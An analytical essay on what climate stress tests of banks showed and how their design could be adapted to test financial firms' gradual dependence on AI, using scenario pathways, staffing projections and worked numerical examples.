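- On the French pilot, Fuchs, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Climate stress tests, bank lending, and the transition to the carbon-neutral economy*, found that participating banks lent more to high emitters but charged them higher interest rates. They also lent more for green purposes.
- On the ECB test, Gschossmann, Kok and De Cicco, in *Bank lending implications of climate stress tests*, found that participating banks cut credit to high-emitting industries, with smaller borrowers hit harder. Only the banks that had done best in the test made significant cuts.
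- On the British, French and European tests together, Bischof and colleagues found no average effect among some 66,000 borrowers. High-emitting firms did lose long-term loans, but mainly when their lender belonged to the half that had become more open about climate risk.

Part of the conflict may come from the data. Fuchs and colleagues used syndicated loans, which several banks make together, usually to large companies. Bischof and colleagues calculate that such loans account for only about a tenth of banks' corporate lending, compared with up to a third for their own source. But their source doesn't show individual loans, so they inferred borrowing from company accounts and assumed that each firm kept the same banks throughout. More than 62,000 of the borrowers had a tested bank as a lender, which left few borrowers without one for comparison.

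The most detailed loan data are in *Stress Testing European Banks' Transition Risk and Lending Behavior* (de Bandt, Nefzi and Werner, 2026). They used more than two million observations from the euro area's credit register to examine how much more banks charge borrowers with higher emissions relative to their size, and whether the ECB test changed this difference. On average, the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

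They then broke the average down and found two effects that nearly cancelled out. Tested banks directed new lending to existing customers away from heavier emitters, and priced carbon more steeply for customers who were joining or leaving. For a new borrower, an increase of one standard deviation in carbon intensity was associated with an interest rate about 0.1 percentage points higher, or roughly €1,000 a year on a loan of €1 million, which would matter little to a profitable coal-fired business.

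Even those results depend on the method. When de Bandt and colleagues accounted for an earlier test of French banks, the pricing effect shrank and the shift among existing customers was close to zero. They also had to estimate companies' emissions, and they tried to control for other ways the ECB was tightening its climate supervision at the same time.

One comparison by De Bandt and colleagues comes close to testing whether banks change their lending because of what they learn from modelling. All the large banks in the ECB test filled in a questionnaire and supplied basic data, but only some had to model their own losses in full. If learning from modelling drove the changes, those banks should have changed more, but they showed at most a modest extra shift away from high-emitting customers and no clear additional change in pricing. De Bandt and colleagues think the main adjustments came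 from taking part and from the supervisory scrutiny that went with it.

The test is imperfect because the ECB didn't choose the 41 banks at random, and banks that only answered the questionnaire may have learned a lot from it. That only the top performers cut their lending can also support the opposite view, since the banks that understood the risk best acted on it. Or those banks may already have cared about the risk, which would explain both their high scores and their cuts.

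On balance, the evidence supports a weaker claim than Carney's. An exercise can prompt banks to disclose more, and can lead those that already have a reason to act to do a little more. None of the four studies shows a bank changing because of learning alone, and such a case would be hard to identify in Europe, because a supervisor always reviewed the banks' answers. The US pilot would be a better test, but all four studies cover European exercises.

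### Better analysis and lower risk

If Fuchs and colleagues are right, participating banks in France charged high emitters higher interest and also lent them more. The higher rates are what one would expect from lenders that understood climate risk better, yet the banks took on more of that risk. The extra interest compensates them for expected losses, but a sudden change in climate policy would affect a larger stock of loans.

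In Bischof and colleagues' study, the more open banks moved high-emitting borrowers from long-term to short-term loans. This makes sense for the bank, which can decline to renew a one-year loan if climate policy tightens. But the borrower's business is no safer, and it now has to find new funding every year. Other tested banks lengthened their loans. High emitters also appear to have moved to less open and less tightly regulated lenders.

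Suppose a bank that took part in a test cuts its lending to a cement maker by £50 million, and a lender that didn't take part replaces the money. The tested bank reports a lower exposure, and its supervisor can claim a success, but the cement maker owes as much as before. The new lender may have studied the risk less carefully, and supervisors can see less of what it does. The economy is less exposed only if the cement maker borrows less or pollutes less.

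Some firms borrowed less. High-emitting customers of the more open banks grew more slowly than similar firms with other lenders and invested less in buildings and machinery. Less borrowing might reduce future losses, or leave those firms without the money to replace dirty equipment. Fuchs and colleagues found that borrowing from a participating bank helped firms improve their environmental performance, which suggests that continued lending can be better for the climate than withdrawal. None of the four studies can show whether banks will lose less money, because the losses they were preparing for may be decades away.

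### Small losses as a reason to wait

A more serious objection is that these exercises did harm by making inaction look safe. Banks and insurers in the CBES projected losses they could bear, and the French banking lobby took the French pilot to show the same. If a supervisor publishes a manageable total after a long and expensive exercise, a government or a bank board can reasonably ask why it should act now.

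Campaigners wanted the Bank of England to act on what it already knew. After the October 2022 letter, Positive Money (2022) called for higher capital charges on fossil fuel investments without further delay, so that banks would cover their own losses instead of relying on public money. When the capital report appeared in March 2023 with no change in policy, edie's *Disappointing Bank of England delays climate risk related changes to frameworks* reported criticism that the Bank was putting off a decision.

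The Bank's best reply is that the CBES figures could not support a binding capital charge. Lenders' estimates for the same companies differed elevenfold, staff corrections raised some loss estimates by half or more, and a later scandal over one damage function showed how fragile the long-term estimates are. A charge based on them would have rewarded banks for choosing lenient models, as a pass mark would have.

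The reply is correct about the CBES figures, but it answers only part of the objection. A higher charge on fossil fuel loans doesn't have to come from a 30-year loss projection. A regulator could set one as a precaution, as Positive Money wanted, or limit how much a bank may lend to a single industry. The Bank of England acknowledged in 2023 that such concentration limits might work better under uncertainty than ordinary capital requirements. It also asked, but did not answer, how much proof a regulator should need before acting on a risk it can't measure well. The unreliability of the CBES is not an argument against a precautionary charge, though there are respectable ones, including the danger of depriving companies of the money they need to clean up.

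The same unreliability also undermines the reassurance, because estimates too rough to show that a bank needed more capital were also too rough to show that it had enough. Both the Bank and Woods said as much, with many warnings, when they published the results, but the warnings have since faded. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) wrote in 2025 that the CBES had shown an orderly transition to bring the lowest costs for the financial sector. But the banks' own projected losses were lowest when governments took no further action, and the order reverses only with staff corrections and the damage that comes after 2050. The PRA's conclusion is probably right, but it is stated more firmly than the results justify.

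Scepticism inside the industry probably had little to do with the published totals. Days before the Bank released them, Stuart Kirk, head of responsible investment at HSBC's asset management arm, complained publicly about "the amount of work these people make me do", according to Murray's *Bank of England warns climate risks to become 'persistent drag' on profitability*. HSBC was then taking part in the CBES.

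### The US withdrawal

The Federal Reserve left the NGFS in January 2025, eight months after publishing the results of its pilot and days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. It said the network's work had spread beyond the Fed's legal mandate. The other two federal banking regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, left within weeks. In October 2025 all three withdrew the guidance they had issued two years earlier on how banks with more than $100 billion in assets should manage climate risk. They argued that their general rules already required banks to manage every material risk.

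The pilot was easy to abandon because no capital requirement used its results, the law did not require the Fed to repeat it, and the six banks had no reason to lobby for another round. Leaving the NGFS took only a decision by the Fed's board. The network's shared scenarios lasted longer because its other members kept producing them and US banks can still download the data.

The exercise's voluntary design explains at most part of this. The same regulators also withdrew formal guidance, and a government hostile to climate policy could have repealed a capital charge too, although that usually takes longer and requires public consultation. Britain had no comparable political break, yet the Bank of England hasn't run a second CBES. The PRA's supervisory expectations did survive there. The PRA has now rewritten them once, and they apply to firms every year, whether or not anyone runs an exercise.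 Large US banks with subsidiaries in London or Frankfurt still have to satisfy supervisors there.

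## How AI has entered financial stress tests so far

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised what it called a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It said that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, "must conduct AI-specific stress testing" so that firms would be ready for "AI-driven market shocks".

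The Bank's deputy governor for financial stability replied on 1 April. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected the criticism but agreed that stress tests and scenarios are valuable when the future of AI is so uncertain. The letter describes three pieces of work:

- scenario analysis of how AI investment, development and adoption could affect the economy and financial markets;
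- AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests of the financial sector;
- simulations of AI agents that trade in financial markets, to find out when they might all buy or sell together.

The Bank intends to use the scenario analysis to inform its existing stress tests, which are mainly about other risks, and Breeden did not promise a separate test for AI. The committee's request was also fairly narrow, because it concerned a market shock, which is sudden by definition. In her letter, Breeden accepts that AI will probably have long-term effects on how finance serves the economy, but most of the exercises the Bank has described since then concern crashes, attacks and outages.

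### A crash in AI share prices

The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* included a scenario in which investors decide that AI will bring less productivity and profit than they had hoped. US shares fall by 45% over six quarters, the dollar weakens, and the extra interest that companies pay to borrow rises by 3.5 percentage points. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points. Lower share prices account for about 0.8 points of that fall, and more expensive corporate borrowing accounts for about 1.1.

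The 2025 capital stress test included a 5% fall in UK output, so the Bank concluded that its earlier tests already covered a shock of this size and that UK banks could withstand it. But the markets for US and UK government debt keep working in the scenario, and the Bank warned that the consequences could be more serious if those markets came under pressure.

AI companies make up around half the value of the S&P 500, the main US share index, up from a quarter in 2022. Even so, they would have to lose 90% of their value to pull the index down by 45% on their own. The scenario therefore describes a general crash that starts with AI.

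Lenders are also becoming more exposed. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank's November 2026 report estimated that hyperscalers, the technology companies that build the largest data centres, would more than double their AI-related bond issuance to over $305 billion in 2026. That is around 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings.

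In this scenario the damage comes from AI falling short of investors' expectations. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which AI works well, profits rise and companies need fewer people. The July report left the labour market for later work, so it covers little of that case.

### AI in the private markets exercise

In a system-wide exploratory scenario (SWES), the Bank of England studies how financial firms of many kinds interact under one shock. Its second SWES, launched in December 2025, covers private markets, where funds buy whole companies (private equity) or lend to companies directly (private credit). These markets have grown quickly, and nobody knows how they would fare in a severe recession.

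The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) describes a voluntary exercise with 46 participants, including banks, insurers, pension funds and fund managers. The 17 managers of private funds supplied data on more than 520 UK companies, whose debts are typically about six times their annual earnings.

Much of the design resembles the CBES. The Bank isn't testing whether any one firm would survive, and it won't publish individual results. After the first round, participants will see the others' aggregate responses and may change their own answers. The Bank expects to publish its final report in the first half of 2027.

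The Bank of England sent participants the scenario in June 2026. It runs for five years, about as long as the scenario in a capital stress test, and is about as severe. Trade breaks down, energy prices jump and UK output falls by 4%. AI comes into the story in several ways:

- Investors mark down software companies because they expect AI to disrupt them.
- Expensive energy and a shortage of hardware slow the development of new AI models.
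- AI becomes more expensive to use, so it adds less to productivity in the near term.
- By the third year, the slower gains from AI are holding back the recovery.

In the scenario, UK technology shares fall by 50%, but so do shares in property, industrial and financial companies. With so many other shocks hitting at once, the results are unlikely to show how much of the damage comes from AI. The Bank could isolate AI's effect by rerunning the exercise with different AI assumptions. It plans some sensitivity analysis but hasn't said whether this will cover AI.

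The rise in the cost of AI could have been a small test of AI dependence, because it hurts a company most when the company has no other way to do the work. But the Bank's published paths for revenues and share prices vary only by industry, so a software company that could go back to human programmers gets the same path as one that couldn't. A careful lender might look into the difference, as banks in the CBES were supposed to look into their borrowers' climate plans, but the published scenario doesn't require it.

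The next SWES may be more directly about AI. Turmoil caused by AI was among the options under discussion in October 2026, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). One source said the Bank had decided nothing, and another said there were options other than AI. The report lists officials' main worries as a bubble in AI shares, weak cyber defences and trading agents that all react in the same way. An exercise built around those worries would again test sudden events, although a SWES has many participants and repeated rounds, so it could also follow a slower change.

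A SWES has no pass mark, but it can still lead to policy changes. Since its first SWES, the Bank has been exploring reforms to the gilt repo market, where investors borrow cash against UK government bonds.

### Cyberattacks and cloud outages

The exercises so far have been about losses. In an operational test, supervisors instead ask whether firms can keep essential services such as payments running, and how they would restore them after a failure.

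Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes three UK exercises. In October 2026 the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a joint body of financial firms and authorities, simulated disruption at a global cloud computing provider. In December the authorities plan to practise coordinating their response to several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. In 2027 the Bank of England will include a frontier AI scenario in its Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST) to examine how individual firms and the whole sector respond to and recover from disruption.

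In research by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding financial firms expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), explains that frontier models can independently find critical weaknesses in software and work out how to exploit them. Defenders can use the same abilities. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported fixing 423 bugs in one month, around 20 times its normal rate. But a bank that has to rush to install that many fixes may accidentally cause an outage.

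In July the Bank of England set out three ways the contest between attackers and defenders might develop.

| Scenario | What happens | Main danger to the financial system |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | Defenders use AI well enough to stay ahead | Constant patching, and reliance on a handful of AI providers |
| Middle case | Large firms adapt but smaller firms and suppliers lag | A failure at a shared supplier disrupts many firms at once |
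| Worst case | Attackers gain powerful AI quickly and firms adapt too slowly | Unfixed weaknesses pile up until a system-wide incident becomes more likely |

Dependence on AI may well grow fastest in the best case, where firms stay safe by giving AI more of the work of finding and fixing weaknesses. After some years, they may have few people left who could do that work. The Bank identifies part of this problem as concentration risk, meaning that too many firms rely on too few suppliers. But more suppliers would not fix a shortage of people, and a bank that could switch between five AI providers might still be unable to do the work if it lost access to all of them.

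The Treasury Committee had also raised the problem of shared suppliers. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party, which the UK's financial regulators then oversee under rules they published in November 2024. The committee wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026. When Breeden replied in April, the Treasury had not designated any companies and was still gathering evidence.

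Oversight should make failures rarer, but it could also make dependence grow faster, because a bank with a very reliable supplier has less reason to pay for staff who could take over its work.

### Simulated traders and surveys

Trading firms use more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding and surveillance, and seldom let it trade by itself. The Bank of England expects that to change if AI systems start to outperform older models. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee considered in November what might happen when many AI agents respond to similar information. If they all sell at once, they could turn a modest fall in prices into a much larger one.

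In Project Logos, a study by the Bank and the BIS, researchers put agents based on large language models in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market and observe how they behave. The work can show whether AI traders would make a crash worse, but it is not designed to show whether a firm that had relied on them for ten years could still manage its portfolios without them.

Repeated surveys can show slow trends that a single exercise would miss. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey by the Bank and the FCA on how financial firms use AI, and they aim to repeat it every two years. The Bank also plans to follow adoption through labour market and financial data.

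But a firm's dependence on AI can grow while its adoption stays the same. Suppose an insurer uses AI to assess every claim in both 2026 and 2030, but its experienced claims assessors retire in between. A survey covering only whether the firm uses AI, and for what, would record no change. To detect dependence, the survey would also need a question about who could do the work if the AI stopped.

The international work that Breeden and the Bank cite consists mostly of guidance, analysis and monitoring. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board reported on how authorities can monitor AI adoption, and in June 2026 it consulted on sound practices for firms that use AI. The International Monetary Fund has analysed how AI-enabled attacks could spread through shared suppliers. The G7 Cyber Expert Group and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors are also working on AI.

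### Sudden shocks and gradual dependence

The table sorts the UK exercises by the type and duration of the shock and by what follows from the results. Supervisors elsewhere may be testing different things.

| Exercise | Type of shock | Horizon | Use of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff scenario of an AI crash | Market fall | Six quarters for the fall, with longer effects | Staff analysis; sets no requirement for any firm |
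| Private markets SWES | Global recession, including a setback for AI | Five years | Aggregate findings; no verdict on individual firms |
| Three cyber scenarios | Attacks and software failures | No fixed dates | Helps set priorities for firms and authorities |
| October 2026 cloud simulation | Outage at a supplier | One incident | Practice for the industry |
| December 2026 exercise | Several AI-related incidents at once | One set of incidents | Practice for the authorities |
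| CORST 2027 | Disruption related to frontier AI | An incident and the recovery | Shows how firms and the sector restore services |
| Project Logos | Correlated trading by AI agents | Simulated trading | Research |

None of these exercises tests a gradual loss of the ability to work without AI. The best-case cyber scenario includes growing reliance on AI providers, but the Bank describes it in a few sentences and has not asked firms to work through it.

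This focus makes sense because the Bank's job is to protect financial stability, and financial systems usually fail because of sudden events. A shock can also expose existing dependence, as when a cloud provider fails and a bank discovers that it can no longer approve loans.

A test that simulates a short AI outage would barely reveal that a bank has lost the staff it needs to work without AI. Suppose a bank receives 4,000 loan applications a day and normally uses AI to decide them. In 2026 it still has 200 loan officers, who can each handle 20 applications a day, so they could do all the work by hand. By 2030 it has ten, who could handle 200 applications a day between them. In a one-day outage in 2030, 3,800 applications would wait until the next morning, when the AI system would clear them, and few customers would complain. If the outage lasted 60 working days, the backlog would reach 228,000.

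The same problem affects how the Bank thinks about recovery. In July it asked whether firms need stronger ways to restore their most important services, and gave two examples: rebuilding computer systems from scratch in a protected environment, and having a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service. Both are sensible defences against a cyberattack, but either would let a firm recover without employing anyone who could do the work by hand.

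A longer horizon would not be enough by itself. Firms could become far more dependent on AI within the five years of the private markets SWES. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in early 2026 that the length of software tasks they can complete had been doubling about every four months since 2023. But AI development slows down in the Bank's scenario, so the exercise hardly covers such a rise in dependence.

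The scenario analysis that Breeden described in April could most easily include a test of long-term dependence on AI, because it covers adoption as well as investment and is supposed to include a wide range of outcomes. The Bank's later work on the labour market could add a scenario in which AI succeeds and employers stop training people for the jobs it has taken over. But Bank staff would have to ask firms whether they have kept enough people to manage without AI, because they can't learn this from their own models.

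## Which parts of the climate design carry over to AI dependence

To find out whether a firm will still be able to manage without AI in five years, a supervisor first has to describe those five years. Organisers of climate exercises already do this kind of work. They write several contrasting scenarios, give every firm the same ones, and let firms revise their plans once they know what their competitors intend. All of this would work for AI dependence with little change. AI equivalents for the numbers that keep a climate scenario consistent would be much harder to find, and the assumption that balance sheets stay fixed would hide most of the risk.

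### Three pathways for human capacity

The CBES compared early action, late action and no further action on the climate. An AI version could apply the same comparison to human capacity, meaning the people, skills and procedures an institution would need to do its work without AI.

| AI pathway | Climate counterpart | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity kept | Early Action | Firms adopt AI quickly but keep enough trained people to take over essential work |
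| Late correction | Late Action | Firms let those people go, and years later a disaster, a court ruling or a public backlash forces them to take work back from AI |
| No correction | No Additional Action | Firms let those people go and nothing interrupts the trend |

If firms keep their capacity, they pay every year for people they rarely need, much as companies in Early Action pay a rising carbon price from the start. If they let it go and the correction comes late, they save that money for years and then need the people all at once. If no correction comes, they may never record a loss, because the AI keeps working and profits hold up. The organisers would then have to measure something other than money, such as how many of a firm's important decisions its staff could still check.

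Jedlička cites the history of public resistance to new technology as an argument against smooth storylines. That history is also a reason to include a late correction, though one may look far-fetched to a bank that has only seen AI use go up. Jedlička adds that some of the biggest disruption may come from people expecting advanced AI, before it arrives. So the organisers shouldn't make the correction depend on a technical failure, since an election or a strike could set it off while the AI works perfectly. They could also vary the timing by country, so that a bank might lose its AI credit model in Germany but not in Singapore.

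The correction should come as a surprise. In the CBES, firms received all 30 years of Late Action at the outset and had to plan as if they didn't know what would happen in 2031. The organisers of an AI exercise could instead collect firms' hiring and training plans for the early years before revealing the later ones, including the correction. A firm that had planned to close its training scheme in year two then couldn't claim, after learning of the correction, that it would have kept the scheme.

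### AI scenarios that already exist

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five futures from the UK's Government Office for Science, is the closest AI equivalent to the shared NGFS scenarios. The office wants departments across government to use it as a "shared baseline".

The office built its first set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five major uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. They discarded the implausible ones, which left 13, and voted for the five they found most varied and informative. In its 2026 update, the office scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Like the NGFS, it gives no probabilities.

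Comparing two of the futures is particularly useful for an exercise on AI dependence, because AI is about equally capable in both and the main difference is what people do with it. In "Augmented Growth", AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved in most tasks for social, legal and practical reasons. In "Transformation Economy", AI reaches a similar level, but people drop out of most tasks and the UK becomes more dependent on the United States.

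The scenario set leaves out any policy response by the UK government so that officials can test their own policies against it. The organisers of an AI exercise would therefore have to write in a late correction imposed by Parliament. The update treats labour displacement and adoption separately, whereas the 2023 version combined them. That brings it closer to a measure of AI dependence, although the number of jobs lost doesn't measure whether the remaining staff could do the work.

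Other organisations have published similar sets of scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, describes four paths ranging from stalled to accelerated progress. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) combines AI progress with trends in talent, which bears more directly on whether skilled people will be available. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, offers five futures, including one where capabilities plateau. The Centre lists the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways among its inspirations, so AI scenarios have already borrowed something from climate research. The NGFS takes its assumptions about population and growth from one of the same pathways.

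Any of these scenario sets could give firms a common story, but a bank also needs figures. The NGFS publishes paths for GDP, energy use and carbon prices that a bank can load into its own models. It can't do that with a score of 5 for adoption. The Government Office for Science says that other parts of government are doing further modelling of how automation affects productivity and growth.

### The missing numbers

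Once climate modellers choose a path for emissions, a climate model gives them a range for the warming, so they can't pair high emissions with a stable temperature. Nobody has an equation that links AI capability to adoption in this way, so scenario writers have to rely on expert judgement about which assumptions fit together. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, but warns that the law, workplace culture or limited access could keep adoption from rising with capability.

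The firmest constraints may be on the supply of trained people. A supervisor can find out how long it takes to train an actuary, how old the current ones are and how many students have enrolled. Suppose a country has 500 specialists in some field, loses 40 a year to retirement, and has nobody on the five-year training course. In five years it will have about 300, unless some come from abroad or retire late, and better AI won't change that. These constraints are much less strict than the laws of physics, but they rule out a pathway in which firms abolish every junior post and still have plenty of experienced reviewers ten years later.

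Climate exercises also have the carbon price, a single number that drives much of each scenario. A bank can multiply it by a borrower's emissions to get a cost in dollars.

A possible equivalent comes from Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, which proposes bank-style safety buffers for AI laboratories. Part of the proposal is a measure called Effective Compute-at-Risk:

ECAR = C × A × R

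C is the effective computing power used to train a model. A is a score from 0 to 1 for how autonomously the model acts, and R is a similar score for how many systems and users it could affect. Regulators would watch how quickly the total rises across the most important laboratories and tighten safeguards during a surge, much as bank regulators can raise a capital buffer when credit grows unusually fast relative to the economy.

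Mehta designed the measure for systems that laboratories use internally, and it would be a poor counterpart for AI dependence to the carbon price in climate scenarios. A compares a system's autonomy with that of the most autonomous current system, and R compares its use with that of the most widely used one. If one model has 10 million users and the leader has 20 million, the first model's R is about 0.5. If both double their users, R stays the same, although twice as many people now rely on them. The formula also has no term for what people could still do themselves.

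The closest analogue to the carbon price would be the cost of keeping people able to do slightly more of the work without AI. The carbon price reflects the cost of cutting the last tonne. Similarly, an insurer that wants to be able to process 20% of its claims by hand could calculate the wages and training needed for the last percentage point. But one carbon price can represent many policies because a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it. An AI exercise would need a separate cost for each important function, since a call-centre worker can't replace an air traffic controller.

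A damage function, which would turn growing dependence into lost output, is further off. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, have built part of the theory. They work in the Federal Reserve System and start from the formula banks use for expected loan losses, which multiplies the chance of default by the share of the loan lost and the amount owed. Their version for an AI agent is:

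expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The blast radius is how far the harm spreads. Nagaraj and Lee's main concern is what happens when many agents run on the same underlying model. In an invented example, 100 firms each use an agent that fails on 1% of days, so one agent fails per day on average. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of ten or more on the same day is less than one in a million. If all the agents run on one model that fails as a whole, they all fail together on one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. Nagaraj and Lee prove that adding more agents doesn't reduce this shared risk. They conclude that regulators can reduce it only by limiting reliance on any single model beforehand, because monitoring and detection come too late.

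The research behind the loss formulas describes its numbers as illustrative and calibration as the central open problem, so a supervisor can't yet use the formulas to estimate losses in pounds. It also deals with harm done by AI, whereas a firm can be helpless after losing a system that has never made a mistake. For now, an AI exercise should probably report its results in staff, cases handled and days to recover. Firms can count these directly, which avoids the NGFS's reliance on a single equation.

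### Why the AI version can't freeze exposure

The CBES varied the hazard but held exposure fixed by having firms keep their balance sheets from the end of 2020. *CBES Reports Survey Report* (2023), from the UK Centre for Greening Finance and Investment (CGFI), lists this assumption as one of the design's trade-offs and reports that participants found the design broadly adequate. They were most satisfied with it as a way of improving how firms manage climate risk, and almost 60% strongly agreed that it suited that aim.

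With AI dependence, a firm's exposure changes over time, while the hazard could stay the same. A supplier could withdraw its service, or a court could ban it, next week or in 2035, but the firm becomes less able to cope as the years pass.

A hypothetical insurer has 120 people who can assess claims without AI. It would need 60 of them to get through a long withdrawal of AI. Fifteen leave every year, and the insurer doesn't replace them.

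| Year | Assessors with exposure frozen | Assessors if current hiring continues | Assessors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 120 | 60 |
| 2 | 120 | 90 | 60 |
| 4 | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| 6 | 120 | 30 | 60 |
| 8 | 120 | 0 | 60 |

If the scenario holds the insurer's exposure fixed, the insurer has 120 assessors in every year and always copes. In reality, it has no assessors to spare after four years and none at all after eight. Extending the scenario, even to 2100, wouldn't help, because the insurer would still have 120 assessors in every year.

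Without the rule that freezes its positions, a firm would say it planned to keep plenty of staff, just as a bank could have promised to get out of coal in time. A better rule would hold the firm's policies fixed instead. An insurer would have to assume that it keeps recruiting, training and automating at its present rate, and work out its future staff numbers from that. Supervisors could check the rate against payroll and training records. In a separate part of the exercise, as in the CBES, the insurer would say what it would do differently.

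A snapshot of today's staff would still be a useful starting point, because it shows how the firm would cope if it lost its AI now. The hazard also changes over time. Better systems may fail less often but do more important work, and suppliers may merge or go bankrupt. The organisers could vary all of this in their scenarios, but if they held staffing constant they would still miss the gradual loss of people who can do the job.

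### How many years ahead?

A thirty-year horizon suits climate scenarios because greenhouse gases build up over decades and temperatures respond slowly. AI capabilities change much faster, so a projected path for them becomes meaningless much sooner.

AI systems are often measured by the length of the software tasks they can complete on their own about half the time, where length is the time a task would take a person. The Government Office for Science, citing METR, puts this length at about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, estimates that it has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The table projects growth from 12 hours at both rates, assuming a 40-hour working week and a 2,000-hour working year.

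| Years after February 2026 | Threefold growth a year | Tenfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 hours | 120 hours |
| 3 | 8 working weeks | 6 working years |
| 10 | about 350 working years | 60 million working years |

After one year the two results differ by a factor of about three. After ten years they differ by a factor of about 170,000, and the larger one doesn't correspond to any task a person could imagine setting. The larger result isn't a prediction, but the gap means that anyone who writes a ten-year path for AI capability is mostly choosing a growth rate. A 30-year path would depend on that choice even more.

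Even the present growth rate is hard to determine. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends on four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed in November and drew on Anthropic's internal data. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attribute around 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year.

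The estimate that the pace of progress doubled ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. So people with inside access couldn't say whether the pace of recent progress had barely increased or almost tripled, and anyone writing a scenario for 2036 has much less evidence.

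The pace may also keep changing. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the current pace already implies a very large increase in researchers' speed. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from both computing power and better methods, so if its pace has doubled without extra growth in computing power, methods must be improving two to three times as fast. Better methods depend on both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must be working four to nine times as fast, which is the square of the speedup in methods. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when progress is fast, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times, compared with the twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

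If better AI speeds up research even more, what Cotra calls a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the LessWrong post forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. A set of scenarios should cover both possibilities.

Human capacity changes more slowly than AI. Firms take time to rewrite contracts and shrink departments, and countries need years to train specialists. A ten-year path for the number of qualified claims assessors can therefore be useful even though a ten-year path for AI isn't. The organisers could put dates on the changes in human capacity and describe AI progress in stages, such as "AI handles routine claims" and "AI handles all claims and people check a sample", without guessing when each stage arrives.

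An exercise on AI dependence should probably cover at most three to five years in detail. The scenarios from the OECD, the World Economic Forum and the UK Government Office for Science all stop at 2030. The Government Office for Science adds a few points about 2040 for each future but warns that outcomes become "significantly more uncertain" by then. Mehta proposes measuring surges in capability over weeks to a few quarters.

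The exercise would also have to be quick. The first British set of scenarios dates from 2023, was published in 2025, and needed a complete rewrite by June 2026. The Bank of England's climate exercise, the CBES, took 29 months from published plan to results. If the length of tasks AI can complete grew threefold to tenfold a year, it would increase by a factor of between 14 and 260 over those 29 months.

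To study later outcomes, supervisors could adapt a method from the CBES, which tested 2020 balance sheets against the climate of 2050 to 2080. The AI version would bring forward the exposure instead of the hazard. On the first day, supervisors would tell the invented insurer to assume that it already has only the 30 assessors it would have in year six, and then take away its AI service. They wouldn't need to forecast what AI will be able to do by year six.

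The drawback is that the insurer skips the years in which it let its assessors go and could have decided otherwise. The CBES had a similar gap, but it matters more here because the exercise is about those decisions. Firms could fill the gap by working backwards from the 30 assessors, listing the decisions that would lead to that number and identifying which decisions they would still be able to reverse.

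### Ten firms and one pool of reviewers

A second round may be more useful for AI dependence than it was for the climate, because firms that lose the same AI service will all try to hire the same people. Suppose ten firms use one AI service to review loan applications, and each plans to hire the 300 human reviewers it would need from a national pool of 1,000 if the supplier withdrew the service.

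| | Round one: each firm considered alone | Round two: all ten firms together |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers needed | 300 | 3,000 |
| Reviewers available | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of the need met | 100% | 33% |

In round one every plan looks sound, because a firm that needs 300 reviewers can find them in a pool of 1,000. In round two the supervisor tells the ten firms that their competitors have the same plan, so the pool can meet only a third of the total demand. If they share the reviewers equally, each firm gets 100. Each reviewer can process 20 applications a day, so a firm that receives 6,000 a day can process only 2,000, and the ten firms together fall behind by 40,000 a day. More likely, the fastest or richest firms would hire first. Three would fill all their posts, a fourth would get 100 reviewers and the other six would get none.

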